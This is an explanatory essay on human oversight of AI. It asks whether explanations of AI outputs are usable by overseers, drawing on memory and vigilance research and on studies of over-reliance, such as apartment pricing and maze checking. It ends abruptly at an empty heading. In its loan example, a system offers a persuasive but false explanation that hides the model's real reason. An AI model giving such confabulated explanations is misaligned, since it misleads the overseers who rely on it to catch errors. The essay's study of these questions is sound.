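# Can AI-Generated Explanations Be Made Usable for Human Overseers?

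## What an overseer needs from an explanation, and the limits on reading it

In human oversight of AI, a person, called the overseer, judges what an AI system produces or does and can accept, correct or stop it. An overseer can rarely look inside the system to see why it did something. A large language model, the kind of system behind current chatbots and coding assistants, computes each piece of text from billions of numbers, none of which a person can read as a reason. Overseers therefore depend on explanations, which here means anything a developer or a system provides to show why an output or action came about, or why the output deserves belief.

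Explainable AI, the field that develops explanations of AI decisions, has produced lists of rules, charts of influential inputs, contrasting cases ("a smaller sum would have gone through") and text. For the older formats, engineers designed a template and software filled it in. AI systems now write explanations themselves, in fluent prose and at almost any length. Explanations therefore take little effort to produce, but reading them takes as much effort as before. Only tests on people can show whether someone with ten minutes and an ordinary memory can use one.

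### Who the overseers are

A benefits officer sees a recommendation to stop a family's payments and has a few minutes to confirm it or send it back. A programmer is working with an agent, an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by running commands and reading the results. When prompted, the programmer must decide whether the agent may delete a directory. An incident investigator has days to examine something that has already gone wrong, but the trace (the record of an agent's steps, tool calls and results) may be too long to read in that time.

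All three are overseers, and an explanation can help them predict what the system will do, catch an error in what it has done, or decide whether to step in. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), the report of a research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, sorts explanations in a similar way, using a scheme from the study of pilots and other operators. Some explanations convey what the system did, some why it did it, and some what it will do next or would do if the circumstances changed. A good answer to one of these questions may not help with another. The programmer mostly needs to know what the command will do, while the investigator needs to know why the system did what it did.

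Explanations also meet only some of the requirements for effective oversight. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, adopt four from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues: an effective overseer can intervene, knows enough to recognise a risk, is in control of herself (not exhausted, for example) and is motivated to do the job properly. An explanation supplies the knowledge. Even a perfect explanation of why a recommendation is wrong won't help the benefits officer if she has no practical way to reject it.

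Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. The article doesn't specify what share of errors an overseer must catch, or how quickly. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, including credit scoring and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates.

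### One refused loan, three explanations

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode. The same application from two streets away would be approved, and raising the applicant's income by a third would change nothing. The loan officer who has to confirm the refusal might receive any of the following explanations.

- A paragraph: the applicant's debts are high for her income, people in that position often fall behind, and the bank should therefore refuse.
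- A table with the exact weight of all 140 inputs, the postcode among them, and the arithmetic that turns them into a score.
- A sentence: the same application from the neighbouring postcode would have passed, and a higher income would not have helped.

The debt paragraph is persuasive, in that it makes the officer more willing to accept the refusal, but it is false about the model. A fluent but false explanation like this is a confabulation, and an officer who believes it will wrongly expect the next applicant from that street to get a loan if she has few debts. The weight table is faithful, meaning that it matches what actually produced the output, but hardly anyone could use it in five minutes. The postcode sentence is also faithful, and the officer can use it at once to predict the next case and to object to this one. It is the weakest defence of the refusal, which is a merit in an explanation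 meant for oversight.

Comprehensibility is how well people can use an explanation for a stated task within a stated time, measured by their performance. The definition includes the task and the time because a specialist with several hours to spare might get a great deal out of even the weight table.

Faithfulness, by contrast, does not depend on the reader. Stumpf and colleagues, who prefer the word "fidelity", describe the usual test, which is to change the factor that the explanation names and see whether the output changes. The debt paragraph fails this test and the postcode sentence passes it.

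Whether an explanation has to be faithful depends largely on whether the overseer is judging an answer or the system that gave it. Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI argued at the Dagstuhl seminar that an explanation can be a sound argument for a conclusion without reflecting how the model reached it. That may be enough for someone checking a mathematical solution, since if every step holds, the answer is right however the model got there. It is not enough for the loan officer, because a bank can build a respectable argument for refusing almost anybody with debts, and that argument would hide the postcode's role in the decision.

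### What a reader can hold, watch and get through

An overseer reading an explanation has to hold parts of it in mind while comparing them, such as the rule, the applicant's figures and an exception two lines up. In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, Miller (1956) gathered the early measurements of how much people can hold. People can recall about seven decimal digits, and in an experiment by J. R. M. Hayes they could repeat back about nine binary digits and about five one-syllable words. A word picked from a list of a thousand carries about ten times as much information as a binary digit. If information were the limit, people who can recall seven decimal digits should have managed only two or three words. Miller concluded that immediate memory holds a roughly fixed number of items, which he called chunks, however much information each contains.

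What counts as a chunk depends on what the reader already knows. In Miller's example, a beginner at the telegraph hears every dot and dash separately, then learns to hear letters, then words, then whole phrases, and can remember more of the message at each stage. The psychologist Sidney Smith practiced renaming groups of binary digits as single numbers (101 becomes 5) until he could repeat about 40 binary digits in a row. Volunteers who studied such a scheme for five or ten minutes also improved, but less than the experimenters had expected. Miller thought the translation has to be almost automatic, or people lose part of the next group while they are still decoding the last. Readers have the same problem with new vocabulary in an explanation. "Affordability index" is one chunk for a credit analyst but several for a newcomer who must keep recalling what goes into it.

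Miller offered the number seven half in jest. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, put the limit at three to five chunks, with an average of about four. He defined a chunk, in terms cognitive psychologists still use, as a collection of concepts with strong associations to one another and much weaker ones to the other chunks in use. His example is the string "fbicbsibmirs", which is twelve letters to most people but four chunks to an American who spots FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* summarises later experiments by Chen and Cowan in which people who could not silently rehearse recalled about three chunks, whether a chunk was a single word or a well-learned pair.

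These findings don't support a fixed rule such as "no more than four lines". Cowan lists seven rival views, including one in which elapsed time sets the limit and another in which each kind of material has its own limit. Memory span does vary with the material. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* cites estimates of around eight digits, nearly six concrete words, four or five colours, and only one or two shaded cubes. Cowan also excludes tasks in which the display stays in view, because people can then look again and refill their memory. Most overseers can do this because the text is still on the screen, so the memory limit causes them to reread more than to forget, and rereading takes time.

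Attention is a separate problem. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. In his laboratory, people watched a simulated radar display, a pointer stepping round a dial, for two hours and reported the occasional irregular step. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour, then more slowly for the rest of the session, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. The review *The vigilance decrement* reports that responses can also slow over a watch of 40 or 50 minutes, and that performance improves after an interruption. Mackworth found that shorter spells, breaks and feedback helped.

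Reading a trace involves more than watching a dial, so Mackworth's percentages do not carry over to overseers. But when the system is good, the job has the same pattern of long stretches in which nothing is wrong and an occasional problem. A capable system also changes how people watch it. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on how much understanding overseers must retain, separate two effects that researchers have studied since the 1990s. Automation bias is the tendency, when an aid is present, to accept its recommendations too readily, look too little for alternatives and miss errors. Complacency is the tendency to monitor automation less closely when it performs well. A programmer who has approved forty harmless commands, for example, may approve the next one without checking it. Lin and colleagues add that fluent text leads people to stop checking once an answer sounds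 right, before they have tested it. This is plausible and would make well-written explanations riskier than clumsy ones, but they argue the point without measuring it.

Then there is plain reading time:

reading time = number of words ÷ reading speed

Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review of reading-rate studies puts the silent reading rate for adults at 238 words a minute for English non-fiction. Language models process text in tokens, which average about three quarters of a word in ordinary English, so an agent's log of 100,000 tokens holds about 75,000 words. Reading it once at that rate would take 315 minutes, or five and a quarter hours. Checking its contents would take longer, and logs are full of file paths and code, which people read more slowly. In ten minutes, an overseer could read 2,380 words at that rate, about 3 percent of the log. Reading the whole log in one sitting would take ten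 times as long as Mackworth's watchers worked before their performance began to decline.

Overseers can lack the time to check every item even when the items are short. In workshops that Faas and colleagues held with psychologists and computer scientists, participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer anyway and found this ineffective and frustrating.

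An explanation should reduce the time and effort a person needs to check whether an output is right, but it can easily increase them. For example, a three-page justification of one exam grade takes longer to read than the exam answer takes to mark.

### How to tell whether an explanation worked

At the Dagstuhl seminar, Timo Speith presented a review of 160 publications in which he had found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explainable systems. A handful of methods cover the properties relevant to an overseer's work.

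The easiest method is to ask readers to rate statements such as "I understand how the model works" on a scale. Stumpf and colleagues call the result perceived understanding. They recommend measuring it alongside actual understanding, because people who overestimate their grasp of a system are likely to over-use it. A rating alone cannot distinguish the debt paragraph from the postcode sentence, and the debt paragraph might well score higher.

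A test of simulatability goes further. People study some explanations, then predict what the system will output for new inputs, and their score is the share they get right. Readers of the debt paragraph would do badly on low-debt applicants from the wrong postcode. But a person can predict a system's answers perfectly without knowing that half of them are mistaken. Error-detection tests measure whether people notice such mistakes. The experimenter plants mistakes, then counts how many of them people find and how many correct outputs they flag by accident. Showing people more of a model's workings can even make them worse at spotting its errors.

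Decision accuracy is how often the person and system together make the right final decision. A study that measures it needs a comparison group that works without explanations to show whether the explanations contributed anything.

Lastly, researchers can give the explanation to another language model, which rates it or tries to predict outputs from it. This is fast and scales to thousands of explanations, but it measures legibility to a model, meaning how easily a model can follow the text and check its steps. A model can process the whole 75,000-word log at once and does not tire after half an hour. A high score therefore suggests that the information is in the text, but it doesn't show whether a tired benefits officer could find it.

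Decision accuracy also conceals something that matters a good deal for oversight, namely which mistakes people make. An overseer can err by accepting the system's answer when it is wrong, which is over-reliance, or by rejecting or ignoring it when it is right, which is under-reliance. As rates:

over-reliance = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers

under-reliance = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers

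The counts below are invented. Overseers judge 200 yes-or-no recommendations, 160 right and 40 wrong, without explanations. They then judge a comparable set with explanations.

| | System right (160) | System wrong (40) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation: accepted | 136 | 18 |
| No explanation: rejected | 24 | 22 |
| With explanation: accepted | 152 | 30 |
| With explanation: rejected | 8 | 10 |

Without explanations, over-reliance is 18 ÷ 40, or 45 percent, and under-reliance is 24 ÷ 160, or 15 percent. The final decision is right in 136 + 22 = 158 cases, or 79 percent, slightly worse than the system would have done with no overseer. With explanations, under-reliance drops to 5 percent and accuracy rises to 81 percent, so an experimenter who reported only accuracy would conclude that the explanations helped. But over-reliance rises to 75 percent, and the overseers catch only 10 of the 40 errors,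 down from 22. The explanations made people more likely to agree with the system, which raised accuracy because the system is usually right. If the overseer is there to stop the occasional disastrous output, the explanations did harm.

### How often anyone runs the test

Published work on explainable AI seldom includes such a table. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched the Scopus database with a professional librarian and found 18,254 papers on explainability from the past decade. Only 253 had terms such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback" in the title or abstract. The researchers read those, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128 included tests of their method on people, or 0.7 percent of the total. Ashley Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, that they had expected 30 or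 40 percent.

The 0.7 percent figure is best read as a minimum. The search excluded workshop papers and anything not in English. It also covered only titles and abstracts, so it missed any study with volunteers that the abstract didn't describe in the right words. Suh and colleagues' published list of search phrases omits "user study", probably the most common name for such an experiment. An earlier review by Nauta and colleagues, which the paper cites, covered 300 papers from leading AI conferences and found that one in five had evaluated with users. Suh and colleagues reply that even if their search were off by a factor of ten, the share would reach only 7 percent. The true share is probably well above 0.7 percent, but by either count most methods meant to explain something to people have never been tested with them.

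The quality of the 128 studies is more worrying. Thirteen did not report how many people took part. Some relied on two or three experts, and many used students to test tools meant for doctors, pilots or security analysts. Many evaluations amounted to asking participants "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?" or having them choose between the new method and an obviously flawed alternative. People are poor judges of explainability even when they know the subject. Suh and colleagues cite earlier work in which domain experts were vastly overconfident about explanation methods they had helped design.

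## How many parts of a simple model a person can follow

Researchers who do test explanations on people have often begun with very small ones, because they can change a short list of rules one part at a time. A team from Harvard and Google Brain did this in two rounds. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reported the first, with 600 recruits, and *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reported the second, with 900.

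### What it costs to follow a list of rules

The explanations were decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules in which the reader looks for the rule that fits the case. An invented one in the same style:

- coughing or checking the news → windy
- weekend and windy → fruit and grains
- weekday and windy → dairy or vegetables
- sunny and grumpy → spices and grains

The rules supposedly described what an alien likes to eat or, in a parallel version, which medicines suit it. The researchers picked aliens because nobody has prior opinions about their diet. Each question came with some observations about a new alien and a small dictionary that listed, for example, bagels, rice and pasta as grains.

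Suppose it is the weekend and the alien is coughing. A verification question asks whether a recommended meal, say a bagel and an apple, agrees with the rules. The reader has to infer windy from coughing, infer fruit and grains from windy and weekend, and then look up bagels. A simulation question asks the reader to pick a suitable meal. A counterfactual question changes one observation, such as weekend to weekday, and asks whether the alien's satisfaction with the meal would change. Narayanan and colleagues used only verification questions, and Lage and colleagues used all three types.

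The lists ran from two to ten lines, with two or five foods on the right-hand side. The researchers also varied how often each condition recurred and how many new concepts, like "windy", the reader had to absorb. They called these concepts cognitive chunks, after the units that working memory holds. Half the time a concept had its own line, as above. Otherwise they left it implicit and wrote out its definition wherever it was needed, as in "weekend and (coughing or checking the news)". The table gives the change in seconds per correct answer, with the range across the food and medicine versions.

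| Change to the list | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.3 to +3.8 | +1.0 to +1.2 |
| One more term on the right-hand side | +1.3 to +1.7 | +1.6 to +2.4 |
| One more new concept | +4.6 to +8.4 | +5.9 to +6.0 |
| One more repetition of a condition | +2.1 to +2.4 | +0.9 to +1.9 |
| Concepts left implicit | −11.8 to −15.3 | −7.9 to −13.0 |

New concepts added the most time in both rounds. In the 2019 estimates, going from one concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added about 9 seconds. Repetition added so little time that Lage and colleagues could not distinguish its effect from zero, although designers of rule lists had worked hard to avoid it. The time added per line differed threefold between the two rounds, even though largely the same people ran them, so the ranking is more reliable than the estimates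 in seconds.

The comparison is also a little unfair to new concepts, because the researchers built the questions so that readers needed every concept to reach the answer, whereas readers given ten rules could skip those that obviously did not apply. The time readers take may depend more on how many parts they have to use than on how many are on the page.

Lage and colleagues did not expect implicit concepts to be faster, because they had assumed that a named concept would spare people a long clause. They suggest that a reader can work out an implicit concept within one long line, but needs two lines for a named one, the definition and the rule that uses it. Familiarity may matter too. Each name appeared only twice in a list, and the next question brought a different alien, so people had no chance to learn "windy" well enough to read it automatically, as Miller's telegraph operators learned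 whole words. The experiments did not test whether names help with practice, but an explanation that introduces a label and uses it only twice probably wastes the reader's time.

Accuracy barely changed. In 2019, no change to the lists had a statistically reliable effect on it. In 2018, in one of the two versions, it fell slightly with longer lists and rose slightly with more concepts, possibly because harder questions made people more careful. This stability is due in large part to the study design. The researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed and dropped anyone who failed the practice questions, which in 2019 left 367 of the 900. In their pilot studies, time limits made accuracy much worse. An overseer with a queue of cases can't always take the extra 24 seconds, and would presumably make mistakes instead.

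Difficulty ratings mostly tracked how long people took to answer. In the 2019 round, each new concept added about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and each line added 0.05. Lage and colleagues warn that the participants were paid online workers, who earned more per hour when a question took less time.

Accuracy does fall with harder material. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019), 1,000 people worked through a model by hand and then said what it would output after a small change to the input. The models were decision trees, logistic regressions (weighted sums turned into a yes or no) and very small neural networks. As the number of arithmetic and logical operations rose, people took longer and got more answers wrong. They could not manage the largest networks, which were still tiny by normal standards.

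### Seeing the workings and missing the mistake

An overseer follows a model's workings to know when to rely on it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 people, that tested whether seeing the workings helps with this. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear model, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed weight and adds up the results. One version used two features, with weights of $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, and another used eight. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predicted price. With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded price, so the groups received the same advice and differed only in what they knew about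 the model.

In the first experiment, participants guessed what price the model would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. Those who could see the two-feature model's weights guessed its predictions best, as expected, but they followed the predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with its weights hidden. On ordinary apartments, people with a model estimated prices better than people without one, but on average they would have done better still by copying the model's predictions.

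The researchers also deliberately included an apartment that the model overpriced, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $1,050,000 for the bathrooms alone, regardless of how many bedrooms they served. People with a model priced this apartment higher than a comparison group without one, and people who could see the weights corrected the model least. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the groups did not reliably differ in how far they departed from the model. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, gave the same results.

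This is strange, because the flaw is visible in the model's weights. Anyone who reads "$350,000 per bathroom" can work out that the model will overvalue a small apartment with a third bathroom, and the researchers used those weights to design the test case. Unlike the researchers, though, the participants were pricing an apartment rather than studying the model.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attributed the result to information overload, saying that the numbers on display kept people from noticing that the apartment was unusual. They also suspected anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind. People who could see the weights had just guessed the model's inflated price fairly accurately, and that guess was still on the screen when they gave their own estimate. In the third experiment, participants priced all twelve apartments before they heard of any model, and the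 disadvantage of seeing the weights disappeared. The fourth experiment removed the suspected anchor by dropping the guessing step, but the disadvantage came back. Half of the participants in that experiment saw a red warning that the mix of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual, and among them, seeing the weights no longer made a reliable difference.

These results suggest that attention explains the extra deference to the visible model. If people had deferred because they found the model convincing, a warning about the apartment should have left much of that extra deference in place. "Overload" still seems a strong word for the fourth experiment, because the visible model had only two features and distraction would also explain the result. The better evidence for overload comes from the first two experiments, where the group shown all eight weights did worst at guessing the model's predictions,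 following them and pricing ordinary apartments. The researchers found that pattern only when they went back to the data, and no experiment measured what people looked at.

The proposed remedies are to warn people about unusual cases, ask for their own judgement first, and hide a model's workings until someone asks to see them. The warning helped most clearly, but it requires a person or system to identify the unusual cases. Asking for a judgement first doesn't require this, but it takes up the overseer's time on every case, even ordinary ones.

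### What readers add for themselves

People can also understand a true explanation correctly and then draw a conclusion it doesn't support. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) tested for this in 200 members of the British public, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation for models that predict the risk of a chronic disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index. For each kind, they judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to determine whether one of the statements was true, but not the other.

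A chart of feature importance ranks how heavily a model relies on each measurement overall. It doesn't show the direction of the effect, such as whether a higher body mass index raises the predicted risk. Another chart showed how one person's result would change as two measurements varied and the rest stayed fixed. Participants tended to conclude that these two were the most important of the seven measurements, but the researchers had picked them at random from those the model used.

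When the explanation gave enough information to judge a statement, 85 percent answered correctly with the two-measurement chart, 68 percent with the importance chart, 53 percent with a counterfactual (the smallest change that would have altered the result), and 50 percent with the model itself, drawn as a tree or written as an equation. When the explanation didn't give enough information, the best score was 39 percent, for counterfactuals, compared with 33 percent for random guessing among three answers. People who wrongly claimed to know the answer were also more confident than those who saw that they couldn't know it, and this difference was significant for the importance chart and the drawn model.

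Xuan and colleagues' study shows that understanding what an explanation states does not protect people from false inferences about what it leaves out. A loan officer who reads that an applicant would have passed with a neighbouring postcode may decide that postcode is the main factor in the model's decisions for every applicant, which the sentence doesn't imply. Xuan and colleagues also conclude that the easier an explanation is to understand, the more it misleads, but their data do not fully support this. Counterfactuals did significantly better than the other three explanations on the open statements, but the two easy charts were not significantly worse than the drawn model, which people found hard. Individuals who understood more of what was stated also did no worse on what was left out.

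Any explanation omits far more than a disclaimer could list. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) proposes pairing explanations so that each corrects the likely misreading of the other. In its example, a model predicts that someone is at risk of a heart attack. A breakdown of the prediction shows cholesterol as the largest contributor, so the patient may think that lowering cholesterol alone would be enough. A counterfactual shows that slightly lower blood pressure together with more exercise would change the prediction, so the patient might conclude that those two matter most. A patient who sees both explanations has a reason to reject each mistake.

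They express the choice of a second explanation Y to go with a first explanation X as

IG(Y, X) = H(Y) − I(X; Y)

where H(Y) is the amount of intelligible information in Y, I(X; Y) is what the two share, and IG is what Y adds. The overlap should be small, or the reader learns little from Y, but above zero, or she can't connect the two. The formula borrows its notation from information theory without the precision. The framework gives no fixed way to compute H for a bar chart or a sentence, and it came without a user study. A second explanation also brings more to read and often new concepts, so the correction has to be worth the extra time. Xuan and colleagues planned to test both the misreadings and the added mental load.

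### Whether a simple explanation can be wholly right

Better design may reduce misreading, but there is a mathematical argument that some error will always remain in the explanation itself. The Burden of Proof's *The Explainability Trilemma*, a newsletter essay on AI assurance, sets out the argument as Shrisha Rao made it in *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025). Rao uses algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of a thing by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Write K(f) for the complexity of a model f, and K(g) for that of an explanation g that also assigns an output to every input. The core of the argument is short:

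1. Suppose g gives the same output as f for every input.
2. Then any program that computes g also computes f, so K(f) cannot be larger than K(g).
3. So if K(g) is smaller than K(f), g and f must differ on at least one input.

No future method can overcome this limit. Rao also argues that regulation can guarantee any two of unrestricted model power, explanations simple enough for ordinary people, and low explanation error, but not all three.

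The conclusion is less serious for overseers than it sounds, because the "at least one input" might never occur. Suppose the bank's model has a special rule for applicants over the age of 115. A summary that leaves out the rule is simpler than the model and wrong about those applicants, but it will never mislead a loan officer. The argument also applies only to explanations meant to describe the whole model. A claim about one application, such as "The same application from the neighbouring postcode would have passed", can be both short and exactly true.

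Complexity in Rao's sense (K) is also a poor guide to what people find simple. A rule list with "windy" defined on its own line has the same K as one with the concept written out, because both compute the same function. But readers took 8 to 15 seconds longer over the list with the separate definition. The apartment model also had the same K whether or not people could see its weights.

The Burden of Proof gives the practical reply that an explanation needs to be faithful only on the inputs the system will meet. A simplified account of a model that reads retinal scans could be right for every scan a clinic will produce and wrong only for combinations of measurements that no eye can have. This holds as long as the system keeps receiving the same kinds of inputs. A new group of patients, a new scanner or someone deliberately feeding in odd cases can introduce inputs on which the explanation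 and the model disagree.

An explanation only has to be right about the decision the overseer is reviewing. But she is often there for unusual cases, such as the apartment with three bathrooms, and a simplified account of a model is most likely to fail on those. She usually can't tell from the explanation alone that it has failed, so someone has to check beforehand how faithful it is on unusual inputs, by comparing its predictions with the model's outputs.

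### Simulating the reader

Experiments like these are slow and expensive, so a computer model of the reader is attractive. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) built one, called CoXAM, in *Rules or Weights?*. They first asked 24 students to think aloud as they used two kinds of explanation, a decision tree and a set of weights, to predict an AI system's answers about wine quality or mushrooms. The students also had to change one attribute so that the answer flipped. The researchers identified seven strategies from the students' remarks. For instance, some students estimated the weighted sum, while others looked at which direction the attributes pushed the result.

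CoXAM stores attribute values, weights and rules as chunks in a simulated memory, and it can fail to retrieve them. For each question, it estimates how likely each strategy is to give the right answer and how long it would take, then selects the one with the best trade-off. It then produces a decision and a response time through a process with random noise, so it sometimes makes mistakes, as a person does.

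Rawshan and colleagues compared CoXAM with 340 people who answered 27,600 questions in total. Weights helped people most with wine, where the attributes had roughly proportional effects, and rules helped most with mushrooms, where the effects were not proportional. People found rules harder to apply from memory than with the decision tree in front of them. They were also worse at working out how to change the model's answer than at predicting it, which is consistent with the difficulty people had with counterfactual questions in the alien experiments. CoXAM reproduced most of these patterns and matched people's answers better than standard machine-learning models used to simulate a human reader.

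A designer could reasonably use such a program to compare twenty versions of a decision tree overnight and test the best two with real participants. It may also suggest why a version fails, which an accuracy score alone would not. But its scope is narrow, since the strategies come from 24 undergraduates and the test data had six attributes per case. A written justification or an agent's trace would need a different model of reading, built from new observations of people. CoXAM also simulates people who are trying to predict an AI system's answers. In the apartment experiments, the people who predicted the model best were among those least likely to correct it when it was badly wrong, so a good score from a simulated reader can't replace testing whether real readers catch mistakes.

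## When people bother to check an explanation

In the experiments with alien diets, people had to work through the rules to answer, but an overseer can usually skip the explanation and accept the system's answer. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, so an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking easy enough. They tested this on 731 online workers, who solved mazes with an AI's help.

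### Why earlier explanations made no difference

Earlier experiments had been discouraging. Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge the sentiment of texts or answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People made no better decisions with the AI's explanations than with its answers alone, but they accepted more of its answers, including wrong ones. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites several other studies in which people given explanations still did worse when the AI was wrong than they would have done without it.

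Some researchers attribute this to cognitive bias or misplaced trust, but Vasconcelos and colleagues think the explanations didn't save anyone any work. Suppose a reading-comprehension question takes two minutes to answer, and checking the explanation of the AI's answer takes just as long because the reader has to go back through the passage either way. A reader willing to spend two minutes could answer the question herself, and one who isn't will accept the AI's answer with or without the explanation, so over-reliance stays the same. On this view, Bansal and colleagues' sentiment task was too easy for an explanation to save effort, and their LSAT explanations were too hard to follow.

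The argument accounts well for explanations that had no effect, but less well for people accepting more wrong answers when they had explanations. An explanation that isn't worth checking shouldn't change how often people accept answers. If they accepted more wrong ones, the explanation must also have made the answer seem more likely to be right.

### Five studies with mazes

Mazes let the researchers vary the difficulty of solving separately from the difficulty of checking. Each maze had four exits, only one of which connected to the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time, close to the 83.5 percent that people had scored alone in pilot tests. The explanation was the AI's route to that exit, which crossed a wall only when the suggestion was wrong, so people could look for a crossed wall instead of searching the whole maze. Participants first practiced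 with feedback, so they had seen the AI make mistakes.

The first study tested 340 people on easy (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) and hard (50 by 50) mazes. Half of the participants saw only the suggested exit, while the others also saw the route drawn on the maze. Without the route, people accepted far more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in easy ones. The drawn route made no reliable difference in easy or medium mazes, although the researchers had expected it to help in the medium ones. In hard mazes, it reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy.

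In the second study, 170 new people got the route as written directions ("left, up, right, up") beside the maze. The directions gave the same information as the drawing, but people had to trace them square by square. People given directions accepted more wrong suggestions than people given the drawing, and about as many as people given no explanation.

The third study tried to make errors in hard mazes impossible to miss. For 16 new participants, the drawn route stopped at the wall it had crossed, and for another 15 it turned blue from that point on. None of those 15 accepted a wrong suggestion, but the group was small and saw only about 45 wrong suggestions in total. Software that can mark the illegal step could also have rejected the answer in the first place, so in the blue-route version the software has already done most of the checking.

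In the fourth study, 114 people solved hard mazes for one cent per correct answer in half of the session and 50 cents in the other half. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions in the 50-cent half.

The table shows the paper's main estimates converted into odds ratios, assuming the originals are log-odds, as their size suggests. The odds of accepting a wrong suggestion are the chance of accepting it divided by the chance of rejecting it.

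| Comparison | How many times higher the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|
| No explanation instead of a drawn route, easy or medium maze | No reliable difference |
| No explanation instead of a drawn route, hard maze | 5.7 |
| Written directions instead of a drawn route, medium or hard maze | 5.1 |
| One cent instead of 50 cents, hard maze | 2.5 |
| No explanation instead of a drawn route, hard maze with bonuses | 11.8 |

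These ratios are imprecise. The 5.7 could plausibly be anything from 2.4 to 16.

The fifth study measured how much pay 76 people would give up for an explanation. They chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving one with the explanation as well for 50. Each choice moved the lower offer up or down, and the gap remaining after five choices was the amount the person would give up. People gave up about 17 more credits for the drawn route in medium mazes than in easy ones. They also gave up about 19 more credits (roughly two cents) for the drawn route than for the written directions.

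The studies make a good case that people's willingness to check an explanation depends on how much effort it takes. But a drawn route is an unusually helpful explanation, because checking it for crossed walls shows either that the exit is right or that the route is wrong. Few explanations of a loan refusal or a medical prediction can be checked so conclusively. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that a reader can't necessarily tell from a chart of influential inputs whether the prediction is correct. Their explanations also always showed the AI's route accurately, whereas real ones may contain confabulations.

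### How much checking is worth it

The cost-benefit account can be turned into a rule of thumb. This is a simplification, not a formula from the paper. Check only if

chance of an AI error × chance of catching it × loss avoided > cost of checking

Suppose the AI is wrong 5 percent of the time, a person who checks catches 80 percent of its errors, and each uncaught error leads to ten minutes of rework. Each check then saves her 24 seconds of rework on average (0.05 × 0.80 × 600 seconds), which is enough time to read about 95 words at an ordinary speed.

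The rule favours short explanations, even imperfect ones. With the same error rate and loss, a three-minute explanation that let her catch 95 percent of errors would save 28.5 seconds on average but take 180 to check. A ten-second explanation that let her catch only half would save 15 seconds on average, a net saving of five seconds.

A better AI makes checking less worthwhile. If the error rate falls from 5 percent to 1 percent, the justified checking time falls from 24 seconds to just under 5, so a sensible overseer may stop reading even short explanations and miss the remaining errors. That might be acceptable when an error wastes ten minutes, but not when errors are rare and disastrous. Yet a disastrous error may affect the overseer no more than a minor one. A benefits officer who wrongly stops a family's payments might lose ten minutes to paperwork, while the family loses its rent money.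 If the officer counts only her own time, she will check for 24 seconds at most. The fourth maze study suggests that raising the overseer's own stake would help, although its participants were earning cents rather than making decisions that affected someone's rent.

People don't calculate like this. They rarely know the error rate and have to guess it, partly from how convincing the explanation sounds. The rule also leaves out false alarms and how attention declines over a long session.

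People may also avoid explanations for reasons other than the time it takes to read them. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, had participants act as lenders who used an AI's predictions of default. When explanations showed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants were more likely to overrule its most profitable recommendation. When their bonuses depended on repayment, however, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. Most of this avoidance disappeared when the explanations hid the borrowers' demographics or looked purely financial, so participants probably weren't just saving effort, and seem to have preferred not to know whether the AI was discriminating. An employer who pays loan officers by repayment rate could create the same incentive.

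### Whether people read the explanation at all

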